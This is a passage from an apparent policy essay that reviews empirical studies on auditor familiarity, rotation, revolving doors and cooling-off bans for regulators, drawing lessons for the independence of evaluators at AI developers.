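Two extra training courses would roughly offset the effect of using a returning auditor, and who paid for the audit mattered about twice as much as familiarity. The result for women auditors may partly reflect whom the workers will talk to, since most workers in these factories are women, and auditors told the researchers that these workers speak more openly to other women.

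General experience had the opposite effect to familiarity with the site. Teams reported more violations when their longest-serving member had spent more years at the auditing company, although each further year added less, and the published coefficients imply that the count levels off at roughly nine years. This is a reason to move experienced auditors between factories instead of replacing them with beginners. Several managers pointed out that sending the same auditor back can make an audit quicker and cheaper, so returning auditors may have reported fewer violations partly because they spent less time on the audit.

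### Better detection or stricter labelling

A new inspector may record more violations than her predecessor for any of three reasons. She may notice a blocked fire exit that her predecessor missed, or write down one that they both saw. She may also be fussier and record trivial faults that a more experienced inspector would rightly ignore, which does little for safety.

The factory study partly guards against the possibility that less familiar auditors reported more violations only because they were fussier. Short and colleagues counted only types of violation that auditors interpret the same way everywhere, and auditors answered yes or no to items such as whether a factory had emergency lighting. But an auditor can still decide not to record what she sees, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not identify why familiar auditors reported less. In Florida, the handheld devices helped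 inspectors remember what to check, which suggests that inspectors had been missing some violations and not just forgiving them. The devices may also have prompted inspectors to record more trivial violations.

A better test needs an outcome that the inspector does not record herself, such as product recalls. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), Ball, Siemsen and Shah followed medical-device plants over seven years and tested whether inspection results from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) predicted later recalls. Ball says in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) that an inspector's results predicted recalls well on her first visit to a plant and much less well on later visits.

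Recalls also became more likely as the same investigator returned for more inspections, whatever the verdict. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that recall risk rose 21% for a second inspection by the same person and 57% after a third. If new investigators were only fussier, their extra findings would not predict recalls any better.

The plant's own behaviour may explain part of this. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Siemsen suggests that a plant familiar with a returning investigator may be able to relax its standards. The investigator could then report the same number of violations as before while conditions got worse. Ball says fewer violations may instead mean that a plant has improved.

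The 57% figure needs some caution. According to Ball and colleagues' appendix, the data contain 4,767 visits, of which 1,285 were an investigator's second to the same plant and only 285 were a third or later. The FDA also did not assign investigators at random. A plant in trouble may attract more inspections, and the FDA may send back an investigator who already knows the case. Recalls would then follow repeat visits even if familiarity did no harm.

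### The threat of a successor

Bank loan officers often recommend how much to lend to a company and later rate how likely it is to repay, so a poor rating suggests that the officer made a bad loan. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied such ratings at a large multinational bank in Argentina. The bank recommended that an officer handle the same company for at most three years.

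In the 2008 working paper's data on 100 officers and 1,248 companies, an officer's relationship with a company that had lasted about 33 months had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. Officers could therefore anticipate a likely handover.

Officers rated companies that were not in default from 1 (the safest) to 3. Hertzberg and colleagues measured how much these ratings helped predict default beyond the ratings other banks gave the same companies. At the end of an officer's first year with a company, a rating of 2 instead of 1 meant that default within a year was 20 percentage points more likely. By the end of the second year, that difference had disappeared and the ratings added almost nothing. By the end of the third year, with a handover close, the difference was 28 points. Ratings had also grown too optimistic during the first two years, and officers corrected this in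 the third by downgrading companies.

Stricter labelling alone would not produce this pattern, because an officer who downgraded every company would lower the average rating without separating the companies that were going to default from the rest. Officers probably kept looking for problems in the second year, since the ratings a computer produced from the accounts and other checkable information they collected showed no comparable rise and fall. They seem to have known about the problems and kept quiet, so in DeAngelo's terms the chance of reporting a problem had fallen while the chance of finding one held steady.

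Many officers stayed with their companies beyond the third year, and their ratings had improved just as much beforehand as those of officers who were replaced. No newcomer had examined those companies, so the improvement came from the expectation of being replaced. Learning does not explain it well, because ratings got worse before they got better and stopped improving once the likely handover date had passed. The studies of Italian audit firms could not separate learning from the prospect of leaving as clearly.

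The officers' careers show why they worried about a successor. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15% fewer companies. If she left the bad news for her successor to reveal, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. A successor who downgraded a company in her first six months suffered no such damage, since nobody blamed her for the loan.

Hertzberg and colleagues explain this with a model in which a bad loan suggests that an officer lends badly, but reporting it at least shows that she is observant. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a skilled officer's loans stay sound 70% of the time and an unskilled officer's 30%. When a loan goes bad, a skilled officer notices 65% of the time and an unskilled one 35%. The bank starts out thinking an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and expects officers to report what they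 notice.

| What happens after she notices a bad loan | Bank's estimate of the chance that she is skilled |
|---|---|
| She reports it | 44% |
| She hides it, and no successor is coming | 52% |
| She hides it, and a successor finds it | 19% |
| She hides it, and a successor misses it | 59% |

If no successor is coming, hiding the loan is better for the loan officer's reputation. A successor of unknown skill has an even chance of finding it, so hiding it would leave her reputation at 39% on average, and reporting it is better. Earlier in the relationship, she also has a reason to wait, because the company may recover before anyone notices.

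Officers in the oldest quarter of the staff, those over 38, did not change their ratings as the handover approached, perhaps because their reputations were already secure. The threat of rotation may therefore have less effect on people in safety decision roles at AI developers, who tend to be senior. The improvement was stronger where the officer had expanded the company's borrowing most, and so had more to answer for. An evaluator who cleared a model and now monitors it in use is in a similar position.

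With a fixed rotation date, an officer also knows how long she can stay silent. The bank got its most candid ratings in only one year out of three. In the model, more frequent rotation always produces more honest reports, but the model leaves out the knowledge lost at each handover. Hertzberg and colleagues could not determine the best interval because they observed only one rotation rule.

Rotation can also tempt people to shirk. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, used data on individual loans to show that mandatory rotation sometimes hurts performance. They argue that its effect depends on how much hard information (information managers can verify) the bank has. If an officer knows a borrower mostly through impressions, managers cannot tell whether she or her successor is to blame when the loan goes bad, so each can do less work and blame the other.

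The same could happen after a change of AI evaluators. If a fault is found in a model that one evaluator tested and another now monitors, test logs and dated notes would show what each knew. Without these records, the first evaluator has much less to fear from a successor.

### Internal auditors who will join management

The loan officers' successors had no reason to protect them, but rotation gives a judge a reason to be lenient when her next post is with the people she is judging.

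Internal auditors, the closest parallel to an AI developer's own evaluators, check the controls and records of the company that employs them. Many companies use the job to train future managers. *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) cites a report by the Institute of Internal Auditors which found that most Fortune 500 companies systematically move internal auditors into operational management. Auditors on this path have little time to build up past judgments that they need to defend, but a manager whose department they criticise may soon be deciding whether to hire them.

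Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs, then tested what they had learned on company data. They found that companies that rotated their internal auditors had significantly lower financial reporting quality than those that did not.

The auditors' hopes of promotion are only one possible reason. People who treat internal audit as a brief stop before another career may never get very good at it, and the department loses specific knowledge when staff keep leaving. Companies also choose their own staffing model, so those that use internal audit as a training course may take it less seriously in other ways.

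Three kinds of control reduced the harm:

- consistent leadership or supervision of the internal audit department
- oversight by the audit committee
- oversight and direction by management

A permanent head can remember what earlier auditors found and teach newcomers where to look. The audit committee gives an auditor someone to answer to besides her next boss. Management oversight helped too, though it seems unlikely to correct an auditor's eagerness to please management. This suggests that inexperience was a large part of the problem.

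Some companies also rotate the head of internal audit. CFO, a finance magazine, describes promising finance executives who run internal audit for three to five years and expect to return to finance afterwards. These executives have reasons to go easy on the finance department, which holds many of the most important records.

FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* lists safeguards that the Institute of Internal Auditors recommends when the head of internal audit comes from another area of the company and expects to return to it. The audit committee should help choose and evaluate the head, and should look especially closely at how she assesses and covers that area. If possible, she should also report to someone outside it. An AI developer that appoints an engineer to lead its evaluators for two years could apply the same checks to how the engineer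 evaluates their old team.

General Electric, whose internal audit department dates from 1913, was the best-known user of the rotational model. In 2020 it decided to end its programme. Chambers (2020), in *Is GE's Rotational Audit Announcement Good News or Bad?*, reports that the aim was to streamline operations, so the decision is not evidence that the audits were poor.

Ending rotation would not by itself make internal auditors independent, because auditors who plan to stay in the post until retirement can also be pressured over what they examine and report. *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (Journal of Accountancy, 2015) describes a survey of heads of internal audit in North America. More than half said they had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to audit high-risk areas.

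## Studies of the revolving door and of cooling-off rules

An internal auditor who moves into management keeps the same employer, but a regulator who joins a company or its law firm changes sides. Researchers can trace these moves through court files, payrolls and online CVs. Most researchers compare the decisions regulators made before leaving with those of their colleagues, to see whether the leavers were milder, as the pessimistic theory predicts, or tougher, as the optimistic one does.

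### Lawyers at the SEC

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 of the SEC's civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms, 11% took other jobs, and the rest were still at the SEC when the data ended. The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether she charged the company's chief executive. They ignored whether she won or settled, because 93% of the cases settled.

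Lawyers who left for law firms won larger damages in cases with damages, but their results were otherwise similar to their colleagues'. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers whose new firms were at the 75th percentile for how often they did this work had won 28% more in damages than those whose firms were at the median. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve a charge against the chief executive. This supports the theory that employers pay for skill.

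Able lawyers may simply win more and get better offers. deHaan and colleagues reply that the explanation hardly matters for policy, since these lawyers were tough either way, but it does matter for a cooling-off rule. The rule would weaken their effort if the prospect of a job had made them work harder, but would mainly affect who applies if they were able all along.

However, lawyers who later joined the specialist firms were milder on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. In both situations, contacts may matter more than courtroom skill.

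The study also examines cases only after the SEC has filed charges. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed out in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C* that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before any litigation. An SEC lawyer can do a favour by dropping an investigation, and the SEC doesn't publish the investigations it drops. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of such favours in heavily reported cases, which are harder to drop quietly, and found none. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still called the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

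### Bank regulators

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. They compared the number of job moves in each state and year with the number of severe enforcement orders. More staff left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, which is the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Even more people joined the regulators at those times.

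Lucca and colleagues interpret this as "regulatory schooling", in which people learn complicated rules at an agency and then sell the knowledge. The danger under this theory is that regulators will favour needless complexity. They also cite Agarwal and colleagues, who found that state regulators that gave banks harsher ratings lost more staff to the private sector.

This is evidence against a crude trade in favours, but we can infer little from it about any one examiner. Banks under strict supervision need staff who understand the rules, so they may hire more regulators of every kind, including lenient ones. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their test is somewhat naive and can't rule out favours on a smaller scale.

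### Patent examiners

The best evidence of favours comes from patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. According to Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, their data covered more than 10,000 examiners and a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left for law firms that file patent applications.

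An examiner might admire a firm's applications and later join the firm for that reason, so Tabakovic and Wollmann used geography to test whether admiration explained examiners' leniency toward future employers. An examiner who wanted to live in Denver, for example, would have a reason to please every law firm there that might hire her, not just the one that eventually did. Cato Institute's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a shorter account of the work, reports that examiners extended much of the same leniency to other firms near their future employer. Admiration for one firm's work would not explain that, unless firms in the same city file similarly good applications.

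Two other results support this. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring examiners, and weaker in recessions. The patents in question also made broader claims and received fewer citations from later patents, so examiners were apparently approving weaker inventions.

Patent examiners seem to court future employers with leniency, while SEC lawyers seem to do it with toughness. One plausible reason is that a lawyer shows her skill to the opposing firm by winning money from its client, whereas an examiner pleases the applicant by granting a patent, and years may pass before anyone notices a bad one. An evaluator who clears an AI model is in a position more like the examiner's.

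### Credit analysts

Credit analysts at rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They compared each rating with another agency's rating of the same company, so that a real change in the company's finances would not look like bias. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers, but not of the other companies they covered.

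Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion about Moody's analysts who rated securities built from bundles of loans. The investment banks that arranged these securities were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts, which suggests that the banks valued skill.

These results can both be true, because an analyst can have an excellent overall record and still favour her future employer. If she rates 50 securities and is lenient only on the two that come from the bank that later hires her, her overall error rate rises by at most four percentage points. A study of general accuracy will therefore find her skilled, and the favour will appear only if the study examines that bank's securities separately. The same distinction may explain why scholars disagree about Cohen's 1986 study of American communications regulators. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz,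 Vij and Xiao, 2023) lists it as finding no bias towards industry, while Lucca and colleagues cite it for showing that regulators who later joined the industry voted more in its favour in their final year.

Some employers seem to want former regulators for their expertise. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms' measured risk fell in the quarter after they hired a former regulator, and that their risk management activity increased. A firm that only wanted contacts would not need to change how it manages risk. However, a firm that has already decided to be more careful may hire a regulator as part of the same plan.

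### Auditors who join clients

After an auditor becomes a client's finance chief, her former colleagues who still audit the company may accept her explanations too readily. She also knows which accounts they test and how closely.

Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, studied companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. These companies had larger abnormal accruals than others and were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures. The auditors may have been too trusting of a former colleague, or companies that already wanted to adjust their figures may have preferred recruits who knew the auditor's methods. Neither explanation requires the partner to have been lenient before leaving the audit firm.

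Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an audit firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accountant worked on its audit for that firm during the year before the current audit began. An auditor can still take one of these jobs immediately, but the company must then find another audit firm, which gives it a strong reason to delay the hire.

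A one-year wait makes the recruit's knowledge of the audit plan less current, but old friendships may survive it. Menon and Williams used data from before the Act, so their findings support the worry behind section 206 but not the choice of one year. The rule's effect would be hard to isolate in a before-and-after study, because Congress introduced it alongside stricter partner rotation and a new audit regulator.

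### What different bans forbid

American law takes a different approach to bank examiners. Congress passed a one-year ban in 2004, after the examiner who had led the supervision of Riggs Bank took a senior job there. A third rule, section 207(c) of the federal criminal code, covers senior staff across the executive branch. All three last a year, but they leave different things open:

| Rule | Who triggers it | What it forbids for a year | What it still allows |
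|---|---|---|---|
| Section 206 | An auditor who takes a top executive or finance job at a client | Her old firm may not audit the company | Taking the job at once, if the company changes auditor |
| Senior bank examiner ban | An examiner with main responsibility for one bank for at least two of her last 12 months | Paid work for that bank or its parent company | Joining a competing bank at once |
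| Section 207(c) | A senior federal employee, defined by salary | Contacting her old agency on behalf of an employer or client | Joining a regulated company at once and advising it behind the scenes |

The bank rule is the only one that directly delays the job, but it covers a single employer, whereas the patent examiners were lenient towards several possible employers. The rule took effect in December 2005, so a simple before-and-after comparison would include the financial crisis. Lucca and colleagues found that regulators move to the private sector more in booms and less in downturns, which could easily hide the effect of a ban.

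Other federal rules apply regardless of salary. According to the July 2023 draft of *Closing the Revolving Door*, former staff may never contact their old agency about a matter they personally worked on. For two years after leaving, they also may not contact it about matters that were pending under their responsibility in their last year.

### Staying below the line

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used the salary trigger in section 207(c) to study people who were still in government. In 2021 the one-year ban applied to anyone with a base salary of $172,400 or more. The researchers know of no other condition of employment that changes at that salary. If unusually many people earn slightly less and unusually few earn slightly more, the likely reason is that people are avoiding the ban.

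The researchers used almost 22 million yearly pay records from 2004 to 2021. For each agency, they fitted a smooth curve to salaries further from the threshold at which the ban applies, allowed for the usual clusters at the top of pay grades, and compared the curve with actual salaries near the threshold. They found significant clustering just below it in 33 of 166 agencies, including the SEC and several bank regulators. Employees there would give up as much as $6,400 a year, on average, to avoid the ban. When the researchers repeated the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed clustering.

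The SEC offers a further test because its senior staff were long exempt from the ban. POGO's *SEC to Close Revolving Door Loophole* recounts that the SEC's ethics official argued in 1991 that the ban would make it harder to recruit talented litigators, whose later private practice would depend on cases before the SEC. POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule* reports that the exemption ended in April 2014, after a three-month delay that let some staff leave before the ban applied to them. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found no significant clustering at the SEC before the exemption ended and a clear cluster afterwards.

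This is strong evidence that some regulators value the option of an industry job while they are still in office. The size of the effect is much less certain. Estimates changed considerably between drafts of the paper in a single year, as a comparison with Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a summary of the April version, shows:

| | April 2023 | July 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
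| Agencies with clustering | 13 | 35 | 33 |
| Share of staff who respond | 32% | 31% | 49% |
| Yearly pay they would give up | $4,000 | $11,000 | $6,400 |
| How many fewer rules these agencies have | 51% | 51% | 15% |
| Predicted rise in leniency without the ban | Almost 3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

The 49% describes only staff who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the salary threshold, because the researchers calculate it from how many fewer people than expected earn just above it. Only 4.3% of employees in these agencies ever had a salary within $5,000 below the threshold.

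A 2007 law bars former congressional staff who become lobbyists from contacting their old employers for a year if they earned at least 75% of a member's salary. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found that staff choose salaries below that threshold. An AI developer or institute that applied a waiting period only to people with a senior title could expect some evaluators to refuse the title.

### Did the ban make SEC lawyers tougher?

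Kalmenovitz and colleagues used the end of the SEC's exemption to test whether the ban affected enforcement. They compared lawyers whose pay was up to $5,000 above the line, and who therefore faced the ban from 2014, with lawyers up to $5,000 below it:

effect of the ban = (change among lawyers above the line) − (change among lawyers below it)

Compared with lawyers below the line in the same office and year, those above it became 35 percentage points more likely to file at least one enforcement action in a year. They were also more likely to bring fraud cases and cases that the defendant contested. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the hope of an industry job had been making lawyers lenient and that the ban reduced this leniency.

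Their simplest calculation gives a reason for doubt. After the reform, the share of lawyers who filed any action fell by 40 percentage points below the line and by about two points above it. The gap therefore opened because the lawyers who had escaped the ban filed much less, not because those who faced it filed more than before.

Sorting could produce much of that gap. The share of this group earning just below the line rose from 64% before the reform to 94% after it, and these figures imply that only about 60 yearly records after the reform come from lawyers just above it. Lawyers who accepted the ban when most of their colleagues avoided it probably cared least about a job in industry, and they may already have been tough. With more lawyers below the line, each may also have had fewer cases. Kalmenovitz and colleagues adjust for the number of lawyers, but they can't adjust for which lawyers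 chose to be below the line.

The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that regulators who protect their industry job options are more lenient, but only weak evidence that a ban makes any individual stricter. The comparison between agencies is even weaker evidence, because agencies where staff cluster below the line have fewer rules but also differ from the others in their powers, their independence and the industries they regulate.

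The studies of other bans that Kalmenovitz and colleagues review have mixed results. Law and Long (2012) found that bans on state utility commissioners held down electricity prices for industrial customers only temporarily and did not affect prices for homes or shops. Strickland (2020) found that longer waits for state lawmakers did not significantly reduce the number who became lobbyists. Cain and Drutman (2014) found that the 2007 law on congressional staff reduced lobbying by the people it covered, but that demand for staff it did not cover rose by an equivalent amount.

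### Recruitment, pay and departures

Overseers worry that bans will drive away their best people, whom they already struggle to keep. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of people who entered bank regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who entered two decades later. Better-educated regulators left sooner. Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that limits on moves might make retention worse.

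SEC staff did not leave in visibly large numbers after the agency's exemption ended. Financial Advisor's *At SEC, Revolving Door May Be Revolving More Slowly* gives yearly departure rates of 6.5% in 2013, 6.3% in 2014, 5.7% in 2015 and 4.0% in 2016. Many other things affect these rates, and an employee who keeps her salary below the threshold has no need to leave early. The rates also exclude lawyers who never applied.

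The pay records also suggest that some of the strongest federal employees were turning down senior posts. Employees who spent time just below the line had received about 30% more promotions over their careers than others within $50,000 of it, and their bonuses were about 22% larger. But as their salaries approached the line, their yearly chance of promotion, which averaged 9%, fell by about 2.8 percentage points with each additional $5,000. They were also about five percentage points more likely than comparable colleagues to leave the government eventually. Those who left were more than twice as likely as other leavers to become lobbyists, although only about 0.2% of all leavers did.

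Law and Long found that utility commissioners covered by a ban served shorter terms and had trouble finding private jobs, which may mean that the bans attracted weaker candidates. In a brief on such bans, which 39 American states had adopted by March 2025, the Cato Institute notes that they may instead encourage politicians to stay in office longer by postponing the benefits of leaving. An evaluator who stayed longer would spend more years with the same developer, so a cooling-off rule without a tenure limit could increase familiarity.

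Kalmenovitz and colleagues also built a model to predict the effects of other rules. In the model, a two-year ban reduces leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%, while roughly doubling the pay people will give up to avoid the ban. Abolishing the ban raises the supply of staff by about 0.2%. Doubling the expected penalty for leniency, through closer monitoring, cuts leniency by half and the supply of staff by 4.1%. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), the researchers suggest that closer monitoring may work better than a longer ban.

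The first half of that comparison is more informative than the second. In the model, an official weighs the benefit of leniency against a penalty that grows with its square:

net benefit = *b* × leniency − ½ × *g* × leniency²

Her best choice is a leniency of *b*/*g*. Doubling *g*, the severity of the penalty, therefore halves leniency almost regardless of the data. The predicted staff losses also depend on an assumed figure for how strongly people respond to lifetime pay. Monitoring may well be the better policy, since nobody can avoid it by refusing a pay rise, but its predicted effectiveness comes largely from the model's assumptions.

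### How long a wait would have to be

A short ban has little effect in the model because it only slightly reduces the value of an industry career. The model assumes that a career runs from age 23 to 65, so someone who leaves government after 15 years has 27 years of work left. A one-year ban reduces the value of her industry career by about 4%.

A longer wait takes more, but it can put off applicants well before it removes the temptation. Suppose a specialist has 25 years of work ahead. A company would pay her $250,000 a year from the start. An overseer would pay $150,000, but five years there would raise her later industry salary to $290,000. During any wait she earns $150,000 in some other job. Ignoring interest:

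| Length of wait | Career earnings if she starts with the overseer | Extra pay she can still gain by moving to industry |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.55 million | $2.80 million |
| One year | $6.41 million | $2.66 million |
| Two years | $6.27 million | $2.52 million |
| Three years | $6.13 million | $2.38 million |

If she goes straight into industry, she earns $6.25 million, so a three-year wait makes the overseer job the worse choice financially. If she takes the job anyway, the wait cuts her reward for pleasing a future employer by only 15%. The wait is most likely to deter specialists with good offers elsewhere, while someone with no prospects in industry loses nothing.

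Besides delaying a former official's new salary, a cooling-off period can make her less valuable to the company that wants to hire her. According to the Cato Institute's brief, a former official's connections lose value over a year or two. If the company mainly wants her contacts, even a short wait may remove its reason to hire her. If it wants her skill, the effect depends on how quickly that skill becomes outdated. AI changes so fast that a year away could hurt both her and the company.

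Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wanted to remove the reward completely by banning regulators for life from working for financial institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. Because there are thousands of banks, regulators could still work for ones they had not overseen. In an industry with a handful of large companies, an experienced overseer might have dealt with all of them and so be barred from working for any. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues for restrictions that vary with the agency a person leaves and the job she takes, which would at least avoid treating these two industries alike.

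Paying an overseer's specialists more reduces the reward for moving to industry without discouraging applicants. deHaan and colleagues mention matching law firm salaries as an alternative to a cooling-off period. In the example, if the overseer paid $250,000 a year, the extra pay from a later move to industry would fall from $2.8 million to $0.8 million without any waiting period. This would cost the overseer another $100,000 a year for each specialist.

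## Case reports of government inspectors who work on site

Pay records and court files can show where regulators went to work next, but they show little about how those regulators dealt with a company's staff from day to day. Case reports show more about this, and there are useful ones on three American arrangements: examiners who work inside large banks, inspectors who work full time at nuclear plants, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspectors who oversaw Southwest Airlines. The FAA inspectors had their own office in Irving, Texas, near the airline's Dallas base but not inside it.

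Most case reports exist because something went wrong. An investigator who starts from a scandal can trace how an inspector grew close to a company and which safeguards failed. But she has no count of the inspectors who stayed as long and did their jobs well, so she can't tell how often familiarity does harm. She also can't rerun events with a different inspector to find out whether rotation would have helped.

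In all three arrangements the inspector works for the government, and the company has no formal power to remove her:

| | Large banks | Nuclear plants | Southwest Airlines in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the inspector | Her agency, which may charge banks fees | Her agency, which bills the plant for her hours | The FAA, from taxes |
| Who can remove her | Her own managers | Her own managers | Her own managers |
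| Longest stay | Five years for lead examiners at one agency | Ten years since 2025, with exceptions | No fixed limit |
| What a successor inherits | Written findings, but not always a record of key talks | A colleague still on site, if that post is filled | A backlog of overdue inspections |

### Deference at the New York Fed

Several agencies, including the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong.

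Beim's 2009 report described a culture too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems. *Inside the New York Fed* (PropertyCasualty360, 2014), a republished ProPublica investigation, reports that a number of people told Beim that supervisors deferred too much to banks. As a result, supervisors were less aggressive in finding problems and following them up, the two parts of DeAngelo's formula.

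One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." METR's evaluator also spent three weeks at Anthropic. It isn't clear whether the supervisor noticed the change in himself or in the people around him, but three weeks is very little time to form friendships, so he more likely encountered an outlook the team already had. If so, a five-year limit would do little, because each newcomer would join colleagues who already deferred to the bank.

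Credit Union Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that some of the people Beim interviewed blamed a lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence among the relationship managers, who handled the Fed's dealings with each bank. This explanation counts against rotation. An examiner who defers because she is unsure of herself needs more time and training, and frequent moves would keep her unsure.

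Staff gave these recollections after a disaster, when everyone had reason to look for a cause. Still, the senior officers who asked Beim to remove the three-weeks remark did not dispute it. He says they were embarrassed and gave no argument, and he kept it in.

### The dismissal of Carmen Segarra

In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. Segarra says that her superiors pressed her to change the finding and fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denies this and says it dismissed her over her performance.

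Segarra had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and journalists made the recordings public in 2014. She sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case that year and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. The courts held that the Fed guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was not the kind of law or regulation the whistleblower statute covered. They therefore never decided why the Fed had fired her.

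On either account, Segarra, a newcomer, disagreed with colleagues who knew the bank better. She may have seen problems they had stopped noticing, or she may have misread a company she had known for only a few months. We can't tell which from the case, but it does show that an examiner's independence can be vulnerable inside her own agency. If anyone pressed Segarra to soften a finding, it was her employer, so a rule that only stopped banks from removing examiners would not have protected her.

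Dudley defended the New York Fed at a Senate hearing in November 2014, where Beim also testified. In the transcript (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*), Dudley compares a supervisor, who makes sure a bank is well run, to a fire warden rather than a police officer on patrol. The disagreement is partly about what a supervisor's job is. A fire warden relies on the building's staff to report faulty wiring, so she benefits from some closeness to them that a police officer doesn't need.

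### Safeguards at the bank regulators

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since reviewed how each of the main bank regulators guards against capture. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Federal Reserve had not finished its system for managing agency-wide risks, including capture. The Fed neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's six recommendations and pointed to work already under way.

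The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had firmer rules. According to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019), the OCC moved the lead examiner at each large bank to a different bank every five years. It also had other staff review the findings before the bank received them. But it did not require examiners or managers to record key discussions with bankers, even though such a discussion could persuade them to drop an action against the bank.

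GAO made nine recommendations. According to Ncontracts, which sells compliance software to banks, the OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on three. It opposed a requirement to document the deliberations behind important decisions, saying that there were too many conversations to record and that staff would speak less freely. The second objection has some merit. But when a lead examiner leaves after five years, her successor may know that the OCC decided not to act on a problem but not know why. A short note recording each such decision and the reason for it would solve this without requiring a transcript of every meeting.

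The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2020 that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had listed 11 measures against capture, including rotation of the examiners in charge. But the FDIC's procedures for departing examiners did not reliably show when someone should review their working papers. After several bank failures, GAO reported in 2024 that the FDIC did not require rotation for the case managers of large banks, who also deal with bank management. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* describes a later letter in which GAO repeated its advice on rotation.

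GAO's reviews are useful for identifying safeguards that are missing or badly run, but they offer little evidence of which safeguards work because they do not compare what examiners found before and after a rotation.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stationed its first 20 resident inspectors at power plants in 1978 to learn more about conditions there, check plants' claims for itself and respond faster to accidents. By late 2024 it had 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations, according to NRC's *Benchmarking*. They live near the plants they inspect, so a forced rotation usually means moving house.

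Congress worried from the start that daily contact with plant staff would cost residents their objectivity. The NRC responded with a three-year limit, which it has since extended three times:

| When | Limit | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover, as mortgage rates made moving expensive |
| From 1997 | 7 years | To save $1.75 million in relocation costs |
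| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

The extensions were made without evidence that longer stays were harmless, though they may still have been right. As early as 1983, GAO argued that there were better ways to keep resident inspectors objective than making them all move on schedule. The NRC estimated that year that the average resident inspector lost about $7,700 on a move.

Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, describes a programme that struggled to keep and recruit inspectors under the five-year limit. In the 1994 financial year, 11.0% of residents left the programme. By 1997 this had risen to 22.3%, or 39 people, and most plants had lost at least one. Senior residents had spent an average of 2.1 years at their current plant, and other residents 1.4. These averages cover only time served so far,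 but even doubled they fall short of five years. Most departures were therefore not caused by the limit, though the prospect of a forced move may have put people off applying. Callan reports that recent vacancies had drawn almost no applicants from inside the agency.

Callan thought the limit had helped keep resident inspectors objective and valued the fresh "set of eyes" each change brought, but gave no measurements of either benefit.

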